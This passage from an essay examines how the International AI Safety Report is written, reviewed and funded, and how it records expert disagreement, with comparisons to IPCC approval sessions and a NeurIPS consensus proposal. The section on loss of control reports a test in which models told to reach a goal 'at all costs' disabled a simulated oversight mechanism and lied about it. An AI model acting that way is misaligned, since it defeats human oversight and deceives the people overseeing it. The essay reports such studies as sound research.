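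This problem would exist even without government involvement, but governments can make it worse. In 2014 they met to approve the summary of that year's mitigation report, which included figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income. Many developed countries wanted such categories. Some developing countries with fast-growing emissions opposed them, because existing climate agreements put most obligations on developed countries and a new treaty was under negotiation. A contact group argued for three days without agreeing. The governments then deleted four figures and all the related text.

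According to a record of the meeting that Hughes quotes, opponents objected to the figures because they feared that "policymakers would draw on the SPM" (Summary for Policymakers) in the treaty talks. Some of the authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. The economist Robert Stavins complained publicly about cuts to a section on international cooperation, though he later insisted in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that he was criticising the effect of approval on that section, not the IPCC as a whole.

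The chapters still contained the underlying material. Some researchers therefore advise readers to focus more on the chapters and technical summaries, which governments don't edit line by line. This is good advice for officials who have time to read them, but the Summary for Policymakers was created for the majority who don't have that time.

### A reason to believe, or a reason to expect agreement

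The approval session comes close to a check by governments with opposed interests, which most AI reports lack. Saudi Arabia sends skilled delegates with a strong reason to attack any sentence that exaggerates the dangers of fossil fuels. If such a sentence had no support in the chapter, they would probably notice, and the authors would struggle to defend it. When these delegates accept a strong statement, that is some evidence for it because, in Goldman's terms, they are more likely to consent if the statement is well supported than if it isn't. Small island states have the opposite interest and can object when a summary understates a danger.

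The number of governments in the room adds much less assurance. Hughes counted interventions during approval of the sixth assessment's three main volumes and found that the EU and its members, together with India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, made 59% of them. Most countries that have attended sessions to approve the IPCC's synthesis reports sent one delegate on average, who can't be in two negotiating groups at once. About 30 governments do most of the work, and the others may be silent only because they have nobody qualified to object.

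Delegates also have to argue from the chapters, so their approval is good evidence that the summary matches the chapters, but much weaker evidence that the chapters are right. To judge that, an official has to rely on the scientific reviews, the variety of evidence and the IPCC's record. She also can't infer anything from what a summary omits, since governments can remove a well-supported finding because it is inconvenient.

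Approval is also supposed to assure a policymaker that other governments will not dispute the text later. Rajendra Pachauri, a former IPCC chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the assessment they had approved. Approval often helps in negotiations, but governments can still withhold their support afterward. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then said on the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks.

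### Where the comparison with AI fails

An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. An AI report published on that schedule in 2026 would follow an outline that governments agreed on before ChatGPT existed. Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one with governments taking part, which could take several years. The other would be a yearly report on advanced AI, led mainly by independent scientists. The International AI Safety Report is faster partly because its chair has the final say. An approval session takes only a week or two, so a panel could add one to a faster process. However, delegates would need time to prepare, and few governments have the staff for it.

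AI companies also hold much of the best evidence privately. Cogley could trace the glacier date through published documents, but anyone who tried this with the biological finding would soon reach the companies' unpublished tests. Publishing review comments would still help readers see which experts had asked for more detail and whether they got it, though it would not let anyone rerun the tests.

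An AI panel could copy the IPCC's procedure exactly and still lack its track record, which includes correcting its mistakes in public.

### The proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, takes the IPCC as a model for getting AI researchers to agree on policy questions. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best available synthesis of the evidence, but says no established process exists for reaching such agreement. He wrote this before the UN Panel was formed. NeurIPS is a leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. His suggestions for it are modest: a working group that meets throughout the year, a special track for papers, and debates at the conference, with surveys of researchers' opinions before and after the conference.

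He would start with technical questions that policies depend on, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to use and how a law should decide which models it covers. An American executive order, for instance, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but researchers disagree about whether training computation is a good proxy for risk.

Agreement on tests would be more useful to the health official than another general statement that AI may be dangerous. If specialists had agreed in advance on a sound way to test how much AI helps novices, she could ask whether the companies' tests met that standard. She would still need someone with access to confirm the answer.

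Industry influence is the obvious difficulty. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding and that many of its attendees and leaders come from them. He thinks the conference can manage this roughly as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can be replaced, but a survey of the field can't leave out a large part of it. Publishing the results separately for researchers inside and outside the companies would at least let readers see whether the two groups agreed.

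Bommasani also accepts Oppenheimer and colleagues' warning about consensus, and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A process that reported only what NeurIPS attendees agreed on would probably cover those risks least.

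## Who writes, reviews and decides the International AI Safety Report

The UK government drew on IPCC practice for the rules of the International AI Safety Report, and *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) also names the IPCC as an inspiration. But the text doesn't need any government's approval. Under the rules for the first report, the Chair, Bengio, has the final say on every sentence, and the experts whom governments nominate can only advise him. An official who relies on the biological finding is therefore trusting Bengio, the writers who worked under him, and reviewers whose objections he could overrule.

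### From commission to first draft

On 1 February 2024, about three months after the Bletchley Park summit, the British government published *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures. These put the Chair in charge "from beginning to end". He decides the scope, picks the writers and settles the content, including the final wording. He also appoints senior advisers, who give the writers direction and support. The Expert Advisory Panel comments on drafts at two or more meetings that the Chair leads.

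A Secretariat handles the administration. Its staff recruit the writers, convene the advisory panel, collate the panel's comments and coordinate the resulting edits. They also advise the Chair on whom to appoint and on making the text suitable for policymakers.

Mila's *Call for applications* advertised one to two weeks of paid full-time work in March 2024 for writers of the first report. (Mila is an AI research institute in Montreal, and Bengio is its scientific adviser.) Applicants had to be close to finishing a PhD or have equivalent experience, and could not work for a commercial company. Each writer would draft one or more sections of up to ten pages, ask experts for feedback, revise the text after comments from the advisory panel, and check it after the central writers had edited it.

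Two weeks is a short time to review the research on a subject such as biological weapons, though a specialist may not need longer. Company employees could not join the writing team, but the writers still had to use evidence from AI developers.

Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. After consulting widely, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which are risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and effects on the environment. Their absence from the 2026 edition does not mean that the experts have stopped worrying about them, though an official who reads only that edition might think so.

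### From draft to publication

Specialists outside the writing team read early drafts of the 2026 edition. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations then read a consolidated draft. The writers, their team leaders and the Chair considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate".

That phrase leaves the decision with the authors. IPCC authors also decide what to do about most comments, but the IPCC appoints review editors to check that the comments have been dealt with properly. Bengio and colleagues mention nobody with that job in their account of the process. They usefully list several groups of readers, but these groups are not fully separate from the writing team. At least five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the report, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, are also the home institutions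 of people who wrote it.

The advisory panel is the only group of reviewers that governments choose. Its July 2025 member list includes computer science professors, national science advisers, a deputy general counsel from the US Department of Commerce and the chief technology officer of Sony. (The 2026 edition does not name the US among the countries that nominated someone.) Judging by their titles, few members could assess a biosecurity test themselves, though they could show the draft to colleagues at home who can. A government that wants its nominee to contribute meaningfully to the review would have to arrange this.

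Panel members also agree to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. This may make them more careful, since promoting a mistake would embarrass them. It also makes them less detached than ordinary peer reviewers, who have no duties to a paper after it is published.

When members disagree, the Chair and the Secretariat look for a consensus, and if they fail, the Chair decides. A member who still objects can ask for a note in the report. This procedure is much quicker than an IPCC approval session, and no delegation can delete figures because they would be awkward in treaty talks. But the lack of an objection from Saudi Arabia or China is weaker evidence of agreement than it is at the IPCC, because their nominees had less power to change the text and knew that nobody would treat their silence as approval.

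### Who vouches for a sentence

Ministers like to cite the number of experts behind each edition, and it has grown every time. Most of these experts did not write the report, as the contributor lists in the three editions show.

| Edition | Stated number of experts | Writers | Senior advisers | Advisory panel | Companies listed as reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 (interim) | 75 | 17 | 26 | 32 | none |
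| January 2025 | 96 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 14 |
| February 2026 | over 100 | 33 | 24 | 32 | 18 |

The writers in the table include the lead writers and the scientific lead but not Bengio. For the first two editions, the roles add up to the stated totals if one leaves Bengio out in 2024 and counts him in 2025. In 2026, the people in these roles, together with Bengio and the two advisers who helped him plan, come to only 92. The stated total must include others, perhaps some of the reviewers.

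Even fewer people worked closely on any particular sentence, and readers usually can't find out who they were. The 2026 contributor list gives names and affiliations but does not match writers to sections. The University of Cambridge (2026) announced that one of its PhD students, Tiancheng Hu, had co-written the section on current capabilities. A student who works on AI tests every day may know them better than a famous professor. But the health official can't apply the advice to look for someone on the team who knows her subject, because even if she looked up all 33 writers and found those who work on biological risks, she still wouldn't know whether they wrote the passage she cares about.

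The disclaimers don't help her either. Bengio, the Chair, wrote in 2024 that the interim report "does not represent the views" of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it, and repeated this in 2025. Taken literally, this is strange, because he had the final say over every word of those editions. The 2026 disclaimer uses the more sensible wording "does not necessarily represent". All three disclaimers also state that the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report.

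Bengio is therefore responsible for the biological finding, and the writers jointly included it in the report, but none of them has promised that he or she believes it. Miller's account of consensus allows for this, but the assurance is still weaker than the publicity suggests. The Office of the Chair described the 2026 edition in its press release as "backed by" the advisory panel, whereas according to the report itself, the panel "provided technical feedback only".

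An official with doubts about the report can send in questions. The 2025 edition listed both the scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, and the Secretariat as contacts for questions about content. The 2026 edition gives only the Secretariat's email address, which is at a British ministry.

### What the public record leaves out

One of the 2024 principles requires reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The contributor lists only partly meet this requirement. They give nearly everyone's affiliation and occasionally a little more. For example, the first two editions note that Pascale Fung, a senior adviser, contributed before she took a job at Meta. But the lists include no declarations of research grants, consulting work or shares, which an affiliation doesn't reveal. If contributors made such declarations to the Secretariat, the lists don't show where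 to find them.

Publishing declarations of interests would not be hard, since the European Commission does it for the scientific panel that advises it on AI. That panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also informally reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report. An official can look up the interests he declared as an adviser to the EU, but the report's acknowledgements give only his name.

The record of comments is just as thin. The 2024 principles call for a process that is "open and publicly known", but the procedures don't require anyone to publish the comments or the authors' responses. Writing in 2026, Bengio and colleagues don't mention anyone publishing them either. So readers know that the advisory panel commented on the draft, but not whether a member asked what "meaningfully help novices" meant, or what the answer was. They therefore can't apply Anderson's test of whether experts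 answer each other's objections, although the answers may have been excellent.

It is also unclear which rules applied to the 2026 edition. The 2024 document says that its sections on organisation and procedure cover only the two versions of the first report, and that the rules should be reviewed and updated before any further report. The government page for Bengio's advisory panel still offered the document in July 2025, when work on the second report was well under way. The page's change log records a new list of members but no new procedures. The team may have renewed the rules elsewhere, for instance on the report's own website, but their account of the 2026 process doesn't mention a renewal.

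The expired sections matter because they cover the Chair's authority over the wording as well as meetings. According to the 2026 edition, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under his leadership, and he has ultimate responsibility. Those statements don't make clear whether he can overrule the writers. An official who wants to know who decided how much evidence was enough for the biological finding can only guess that the old arrangement continued. The requirement to be transparent about interests is more likely to still apply, because it comes before the sections that covered only the first report.

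### The British government's part

The British government has more opportunities to influence the report than any other government. The UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), supplied nine of the fourteen Secretariat staff listed in 2026, and Mila supplied the other five. In July 2025, the British member of the advisory panel was DSIT's chief scientific adviser.

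DSIT also pays for much of the work. According to a procurement notice, DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), the institute needed an outside organisation to "source, onboard, contract, employ and pay" the people who would produce the second report. In May 2025 DSIT chose Mila, without inviting competing bids, for a contract worth £720,000 and running from June 2025 to March 2026. The British government thus pays Mila, which Bengio advises, to hire the people who write under his leadership. This arrangement keeps the writers off the government's payroll. The notices are public, but a reader of the report would have to know where to look for them.

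The Secretariat's duty to help make the text suitable for policymakers could matter more than it seems. For example, the front pages of the 2026 edition omit Anthropic's admission that it had no definitive evidence. The lead writers may have been short of space, and there is no sign that the Secretariat was involved, but the 2024 rules provided for it to advise on this kind of decision.

The International AI Safety Report responds to worries about government influence by stating that its writers had full discretion over the content. They would know, but they would also be embarrassed to say otherwise, so a finding that the sponsor would rather not read is better evidence. One of the key developments in the 2026 edition may be such a finding. Bengio and colleagues write that reliable testing before release has become harder and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The institute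 that hosts the Secretariat tests models before release. The finding could also help the institute argue for more funding, but a reader who believes it will have less confidence in the institute's own results.

The Crown also owns the text, but the British government releases it under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy, translate and republish it. The government therefore could not easily suppress an edition it came to dislike. It would have more influence by threatening to withdraw money and staff from the next one.

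A permanent home elsewhere would reduce that influence. Pouget and colleagues (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, wanted such a home for the yearly report on advanced AI and suggested the international network of government AI safety institutes as one candidate. On its web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government said it would provide the Secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term home. The Secretariat of the 2026 edition was still in London and Montreal.

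### Companies as reviewers

On the same page, the government claimed there had been "no industry or government influence over the content". It also credited industry leaders with "valuable input" to the review, and Bengio thanked companies and civil society for feedback that made the 2025 edition more comprehensive. Companies therefore did influence the content, in the ordinary sense. The government presumably meant that no company could insist on a change, a weaker and more believable claim.

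OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose tests produced the biological finding, all reviewed the 2026 edition. There is a good case for letting them, because they may be the only ones who can correct some mistakes that would mislead officials. For example, a writer might assume that a company tested the version of a model it later sold, when it actually tested an earlier version without filters. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reviewed the 2025 edition, but no large Chinese developer is on the 2026 list of reviewers, so the passages on Chinese models may have had less of this checking.

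A company can present a request for gentler wording as a factual correction, and it may be one. For example, if OpenAI had asked the writers to put "without definitive evidence" next to the finding on the front page (nothing suggests it did), the change would have made the sentence more accurate and less alarming. But a company that wants to advertise the power of its models might prefer the alarming version. Without seeing the companies' comments, outsiders can't tell which changes the companies wanted or whether the writers resisted any.

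The published list of reviewers is a partial remedy, because readers can see which companies saw the draft and read the passages about them more carefully. But the list doesn't make every reviewer's ties to industry clear. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, appears under civil society. Bengio and colleagues also name about 70 informal reviewers without giving their employers. One of them is James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

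### One Chair

The 2024 rules contain no procedure for choosing or replacing the Chair. The British government commissioned Bengio and later announced that he would stay for 2025. The IPCC's member governments, by contrast, elect the Bureau that chooses its authors. If Bengio had a bias, he could pass it on through his choice of writers and advisers, without editing the text himself. Miller's condition of diversity would then fail, and a long list of universities would hide the failure.

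Bengio also has interests of his own. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build advanced AI that is trustworthy and safe, according to *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, an AFP interview published in The Korea Times (2026) in September. LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, both of which nominate members of the advisory panel. An organisation that builds safer AI has more to offer if governments think that ordinary AI is dangerous. The contributor list in the 2026 edition gives LawZero beside his name but doesn't explain what it does. None of this shows that he slanted the text, but Hardwig would count it as a stake in the answer, and the 2024 principle on contributors' interests exists so that readers can weigh such interests for themselves.

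The best defence of the Chair's choices is the range of views among the people he picked. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for the technology. Narayanan's co-author, Sayash Kapoor, was in the writing group for both full editions. A Chair who wanted only agreement would not have invited them. Only the review comments would show how much they changed the report.

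Having one person in charge also makes it easier to assign blame. Bengio is responsible for anything important that the International AI Safety Report omits. With an IPCC summary, an outsider may have to reconstruct a week of negotiations between delegations to find out who removed something.

Bengio tries to keep his own opinions separate from the report. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), before the 2026 edition launched, he predicted that countries would find it in their interest to reach an international agreement on AI, and made clear that he was speaking as a researcher and not as Chair. Listeners may not remember the distinction, but a careful official can use it by comparing his public statements with the report. In September 2026 he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, while the interim report describes loss of control as a risk that could emerge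 and whose likelihood researchers dispute. The comparison is rough because the evidence changed in the two years between them. But where the report is more cautious than Bengio, the official has some reason to think that his colleagues or the evidence restrained him, and where it closely matches his public statements, she should look harder at the sources.

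## How the International AI Safety Report records disagreement

When the Expert Advisory Panel can't agree on a passage of the International AI Safety Report, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects may have a differing view printed. Only one member's objections have ever appeared this way. Officials will learn more about the experts' disagreements from sentences about what "some experts" and "others" think, though these are often vague about who the experts are and how many there are.

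### The only page of differing views

Bengio's interim report of May 2024 has a page near the end headed "Differing views". Panel members had seen a near-final draft, and those who still disagreed could have their views noted. The page contains two notes, both from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

In one note, Seoighe called the general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. He thought this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the other, he wanted future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democracy and the information people receive, and to discuss regulation as well as technical fixes. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments carried out before anyone builds or deploys a system,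 and called their absence a significant omission.

Neither note disputes a finding. Seoighe doesn't claim that the text overstates the likelihood of a risk or relies on a study too weak to support it. A health ministry official who wants to know whether anyone on the panel doubted the passage on biological weapons can learn from the page only that nobody asked to have such a doubt printed.

The lack of other printed objections is weak evidence that nobody else had one. A printed objection carries the member's name and country, and governments at the IPCC have shown that they dislike being named this way. Only panel members had the option, which excluded the writers and senior advisers, who included many of the active AI researchers. The contributors write at the front of the same report that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", so two notes from one member can't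 cover all their disagreements.

In his Chair's note, Bengio acknowledged that the field was far from a consensus on many important questions. He also said he expected the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how convincing particular studies were, given their methods. This would be more useful to officials than extra names on the report's "Differing views" page, because they mainly want to know which side has the better evidence.

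The contents lists of the January 2025 and February 2026 editions include no "Differing views" page. The 2024 rules still applied to the 2025 edition, so panel members presumably still had the option of a printed note. They may all have been satisfied, the objectors may have got the changes they wanted, or they may have decided that a note wasn't worth the trouble. It isn't clear whether the option still existed for the 2026 edition.

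Seoighe was still on the panel in 2025, and that year's edition seems to address his complaint about tone. Bengio and colleagues end its key findings with a paragraph that begins "AI does not happen to us", in which they warn that uncertainty can make people fatalistic. They did less to meet his request about human rights. In 2026 they mention human rights among the broader concerns that they leave mainly to other assessments, such as the UN Panel's.

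The contributors' statement about their own disagreements has become milder too. The 2024 and 2025 editions both describe these disagreements as "minor and major", while the 2026 edition says only that the contributors "differ on some points". They may agree more than before, or the narrower range of subjects may have left them less to disagree about. Bengio and colleagues don't explain the change.

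### How fast AI will improve

A sentence about a disagreement is most useful to an official if it states how many experts hold each view, who they are, why they differ, and what evidence would settle the matter. Few sentences in any report include all of this. But the three editions of the International AI Safety Report cover some of the same disputes, so readers can check whether the later editions describe them better.

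The executive summary of Bengio's interim report records a dispute about the pace of AI progress. Some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The summary gives no numbers or names, but it does explain the split. The experts disagreed about whether rapid progress required new breakthroughs or could come from refining existing methods and "scaling", which means training models with more and more computing power and data.

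The chapter explains both positions properly. Some researchers thought that models had already made real gains in understanding and reasoning, and that much more computing power, with perhaps moderate new ideas, could bring them to a broadly human level at most cognitive tasks. The sceptics thought that deep learning, the method behind today's models, lacked essential parts of intelligence, such as causal reasoning, common sense and a flexible model of the world. Readers can identify some of these people through the numbered references. Bengio and his co-writers add that the two views may be compatible, since models could reason worse than most people and still improve with each generation. They knew of no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress.

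In the January 2025 edition, Bengio and his co-writers list as a key finding that further advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". The executive summary again traces the dispute to different views of scaling, and adds that companies had found a new kind of scaling, in which a trained model uses more computation on each problem. The summary no longer mentions that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome. A finding this broad is nearly impossible to refute, and officials can't do much with it.

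The 2026 summary describes possible trajectories of AI progress, whereas earlier summaries described experts' views. Bengio and colleagues write that progress until 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and they give examples of what might slow it down or speed it up. They attach no probability to "plausibly". They mention only in the chapter that there is "little expert consensus" on which trajectory is most likely.

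The reasons for doubt have also changed. The doubters in the 2026 chapter worry mainly that developers will run short of energy, good data or investors' money, or that gains in mathematics and programming won't carry over to fields such as law. The older objection, that deep learning lacks something essential, is now much less prominent. Readers can't tell whether the people who made it in 2024 have changed their minds or the report's writers now find it less interesting.

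The 2026 edition is clearly better at identifying what evidence would help. Each section lists evidence gaps, a feature the series introduced in 2025. For the pace of progress, the gaps include whether there will be enough training data after 2030, whether chip factories and power stations can keep up, and how far AI can speed up AI research. An official can follow some of these herself without access to a model, for example by checking whether companies are still building data centres.

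### Whether people could lose control of AI

Each edition also discusses "loss of control", meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The editions describe the range of expert opinion in similar sentences, but the groups of experts in those sentences change between editions.

| Edition | Experts who find it implausible | Experts who find it likely | Experts in between |
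| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Mentioned | Mentioned | See a "low-likelihood" risk that deserves consideration because it is so severe |
| January 2025 | Mentioned | Mentioned | See a "modest-likelihood" risk that warrants attention because it could be so severe |
| February 2026 | Mentioned | Not mentioned separately | See scenarios "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because they could be so severe |

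An official who reads only the 2026 sentence won't learn that some experts have called loss of control likely, since "sufficiently likely" to merit attention could mean a 2% chance when the outcome is this bad. The change from "low" to "modest" a year earlier might reflect growing concern, or just a different writer's word choice.

The three sentences can't show whether expert opinion has changed, because they are about slightly different things. The 2025 sentence concerns loss of control "within the next several years", while the other two have no time limit. The definition also changed. In 2024, loss of control meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even if they were clearly causing harm. In 2026, it meant that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

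None of these sentences gives the number of experts who hold each view. Bengio's interim report does include one count, of the several hundred AI researchers who had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The report notes that the statement doesn't mention loss of control. The count also doesn't show how many researchers disagree, because people who aren't worried seldom organise petitions to say so.

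In the 2026 chapter, Bengio and colleagues cite six sources for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they aren't. Readers can look up these sources to see who argues for each view and why, but the counts don't measure how common each view is.

The 2026 edition improves most in how it records the reasons for disagreement. Some sceptics think AI systems will never develop the capabilities they would need to escape control. Others think monitoring will catch and stop dangerous behaviour. The sentence treats these people as one camp, but they should give a minister different advice. Someone who relies on monitoring to prevent a disaster has good reason to want governments to make sure it exists and works, so they may favour much the same policies as someone who is worried.

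Bengio and colleagues also divide the question of whether people could lose control of AI systems into three parts. The systems would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or permission to move money. An official will learn much more by asking an expert which of these he doubts than by asking whether he finds the whole scenario plausible.

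Experts can read the same experiment differently. In one laboratory test, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. A worried reader will see an early form of dangerous behaviour, while a sceptical one will see a model doing roughly what the prompt asked. Bengio and colleagues report the result fairly and add that real loss of control would require several capabilities to work together over long periods, which was beyond the systems of 2025. They say that the field lacks detailed threat models and agreed danger thresholds, but they don't describe a result that ought to change either side's mind, which would be very useful even as a rough guess.

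The writers record disagreement better in the passages on jobs. In 2024 Bengio and his co-writers reported that extreme scenarios of mass automation were "relatively fringe" among economists, which gives a reader at least some idea of how many hold that view. In 2026 they traced the economists' dispute partly to different assumptions, which a labour ministry official can consider for herself, about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

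The health official has less information. The 2026 executive summary mentions no dispute over the biological finding, but notes that it remains difficult to assess how far "material barriers" still constrain people who want biological or chemical weapons. This could mean that nobody knows, or that two groups of specialists are each fairly confident and contradict each other. If nobody knows, she may have to wait for research, but if specialists disagree, she could call someone from each group this week.

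### Scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 edition

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues used material from two outside organisations to try to make the uncertainty about progress more concrete. One of these, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, developed four scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What would lead there |
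| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make mistakes and need a lot of help | Existing methods reach fundamental limits, or investment falls sharply |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can operate a computer, but struggle to learn new skills | Scaling still helps, but less than before, and reasoning methods don't generalise well |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month, under high-level direction | Computing power and data keep growing, and new methods overcome current weaknesses |
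| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | Breakthroughs, with AI contributing more and more to its own development |

These four scenarios are much more useful than "slow to extremely rapid" because they describe what each possibility would look like. An official can test a policy against all four, and the descriptions help her recognise which one is happening. If reasoning methods that work in mathematics fail in other subjects, for instance, that counts in favour of the slower scenarios. The "slows" scenario also includes some of the 2024 sceptics' argument, since in it developers struggle to give AI systems creativity and the ability to keep learning.

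The International AI Safety Report doesn't assign probabilities to its four scenarios. Bengio and colleagues write that all four are plausible, and a hurried reader may give each a 25% chance, which nobody has claimed. The report also doesn't identify which experts expect which scenario.

Forecasts fill part of this gap. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in a mathematics test called FrontierMath. Anyone can check these figures against later scores, which is impossible with a statement that experts disagree. If the forecasts turn out far too low or too high, an official will know to be wary of the same experts' other forecasts.

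A pilot study that Bengio and colleagues also cite comes closest to recording a disagreement well, because it shows roughly who holds each view and how far apart they are. Participants estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with good records of prediction.

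She also gets a clue about the reason. When forecasters were asked to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, presumably from the superforecasters' 8%. Their caution therefore seems to be more about whether AI will get that good than about what would happen if it did. Confirming this would require the AI experts' answer to the same question, which Bengio and colleagues don't give. They also don't report how many people took part or how widely the answers varied, and a median of 8% is compatible with a few people answering 60%.

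The 2026 edition has no comparable figures for loss of control. These would be harder to obtain, because people would first have to agree on what counts as losing control, and many would distrust the answers. But an official would learn more from even a bad survey with a precise question than from the words "some" and "others", as long as she could see how the organisers chose the respondents.

### What the narrower scope removed

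AI experts also disagree about which risks deserve attention. Some researchers have long complained that speculation about future catastrophes distracts governments from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans and jobs. The report's first two editions partly avoided this argument by covering both kinds of risk at length.

The 2026 edition covers only emerging risks, whereas the 2025 edition also covered well-established harms such as bias. Bengio and colleagues have sensible reasons for the narrower scope. Acting on poor evidence is hardest where scientists understand least, and the UN Panel can cover the broader concerns. But the narrower scope also hides a disagreement, because readers can no longer compare the evidence for bias with the much thinner evidence for loss of control.

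Some people who might have argued for a different balance have also left. Emma Strubell, who has studied AI's energy use, and Shayne Longpre, who has studied the sources and licences of training data, were in the writing group for the 2025 edition but not for the next one. This is understandable if the next edition no longer covers their subjects, but it means that agreement among the remaining contributors is agreement within a group chosen partly for its interest in emerging risks.

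### Critics inside and outside

The contributor lists include both people who think the risks are exaggerated and people who think they are underestimated. Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, has been a senior adviser for all three editions. Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu joined him in 2025. Acemoglu expects much smaller economic gains from AI than its developers do.

However, the people who disagree most about AI risk are missing from the three lists. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has called talk of an existential threat "complete B.S." He isn't listed, although Meta, where he was chief AI scientist until late 2025, reviewed both full editions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that using present methods to build AI much smarter than people would almost certainly kill everyone, isn't listed either. Outsiders don't know whether Bengio invited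 them.

The International AI Safety Report can describe the views of people who did not contribute to it, and in 2024 it set out the case against deep learning quite fully. But those people can't object to a poor summary of their position before publication. Officials who find a summary like this in the report should treat it as a pointer to the critics' own writing. They should also be careful with claims about what contributors agree on, since some of the people most likely to disagree did not contribute.

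### The United States and the 2026 edition

A government can withhold its support from the whole report without identifying anything wrong in it, as the United States did in 2026. Saif M. Khan, an official from the US Department of Commerce, had represented the country on the panel for the 2024 and 2025 editions. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

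The reasons are unknown. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. The government may have objected to the content, or it may have wanted fewer international commitments, since it had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

The report needs no government's approval and carries a disclaimer about governments' views, so it is unclear what there was to sign. In practice, countries supported the report by nominating someone to the panel and letting their names appear. The United States refused, and the visible effect is its absence from the list of nominating countries.

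Readers of the 2026 edition could easily overlook that the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has dropped out, because the front pages do not mention it. In 2025, Bengio wrote that 30 countries had nominated panel members, along with the OECD, the EU and the UN. The 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", and the press release from the report's Office of the Chair uses almost the same words. The figure did not fall below 30 because it now includes the three organisations.

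Goldman's reasoning about endorsements also applies to refusals. The American refusal is evidence against the biological finding only if the United States was more likely to refuse when the finding was false than when it was true. If it would have refused any international report on AI that winter, the health official can learn nothing about the biological finding from the refusal. The report still had access to American expertise, since many American academics remained among the writers and advisers, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the draft.

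She would have learned far more from a differing view. Seoighe's notes are limited, but they include a name, a subject and a reason, so a reader can check them against the report and judge whether he was right. If the United States had objected to a particular passage in the same way, other governments could have checked that passage first. As it is, they can't tell whether it objected to any particular passage.

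The refusal matters more for diplomacy. Governments say they use the report partly because it provides a common set of facts, but negotiators can't assume that American officials accept those facts. Because of the disclaimers, they couldn't fully assume this before the refusal either.

### Whether experts should speak with one voice

In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher and historian of science John Beatty described a panel that made a very different choice. In the 1950s, a group of American geneticists had to advise on the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They disagreed, and had to weigh reporting their disagreement accurately against the benefits of a consensus. They were concerned about their credibility and authority as experts, and they presented a position as jointly accepted that hid real differences.

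There is a decent case for presenting a joint position instead of recording disagreement. An agency that has to set a dose limit needs a number, and people who can't judge which experts to trust may learn little from a record of their disagreements. Interested parties can also exploit open dissent. Tobacco companies spent decades promoting the few scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer, so that the question would seem unsettled. A joint position needn't be dishonest if readers understand that the members have accepted it for a practical purpose, which is roughly how Miller thinks of consensus.

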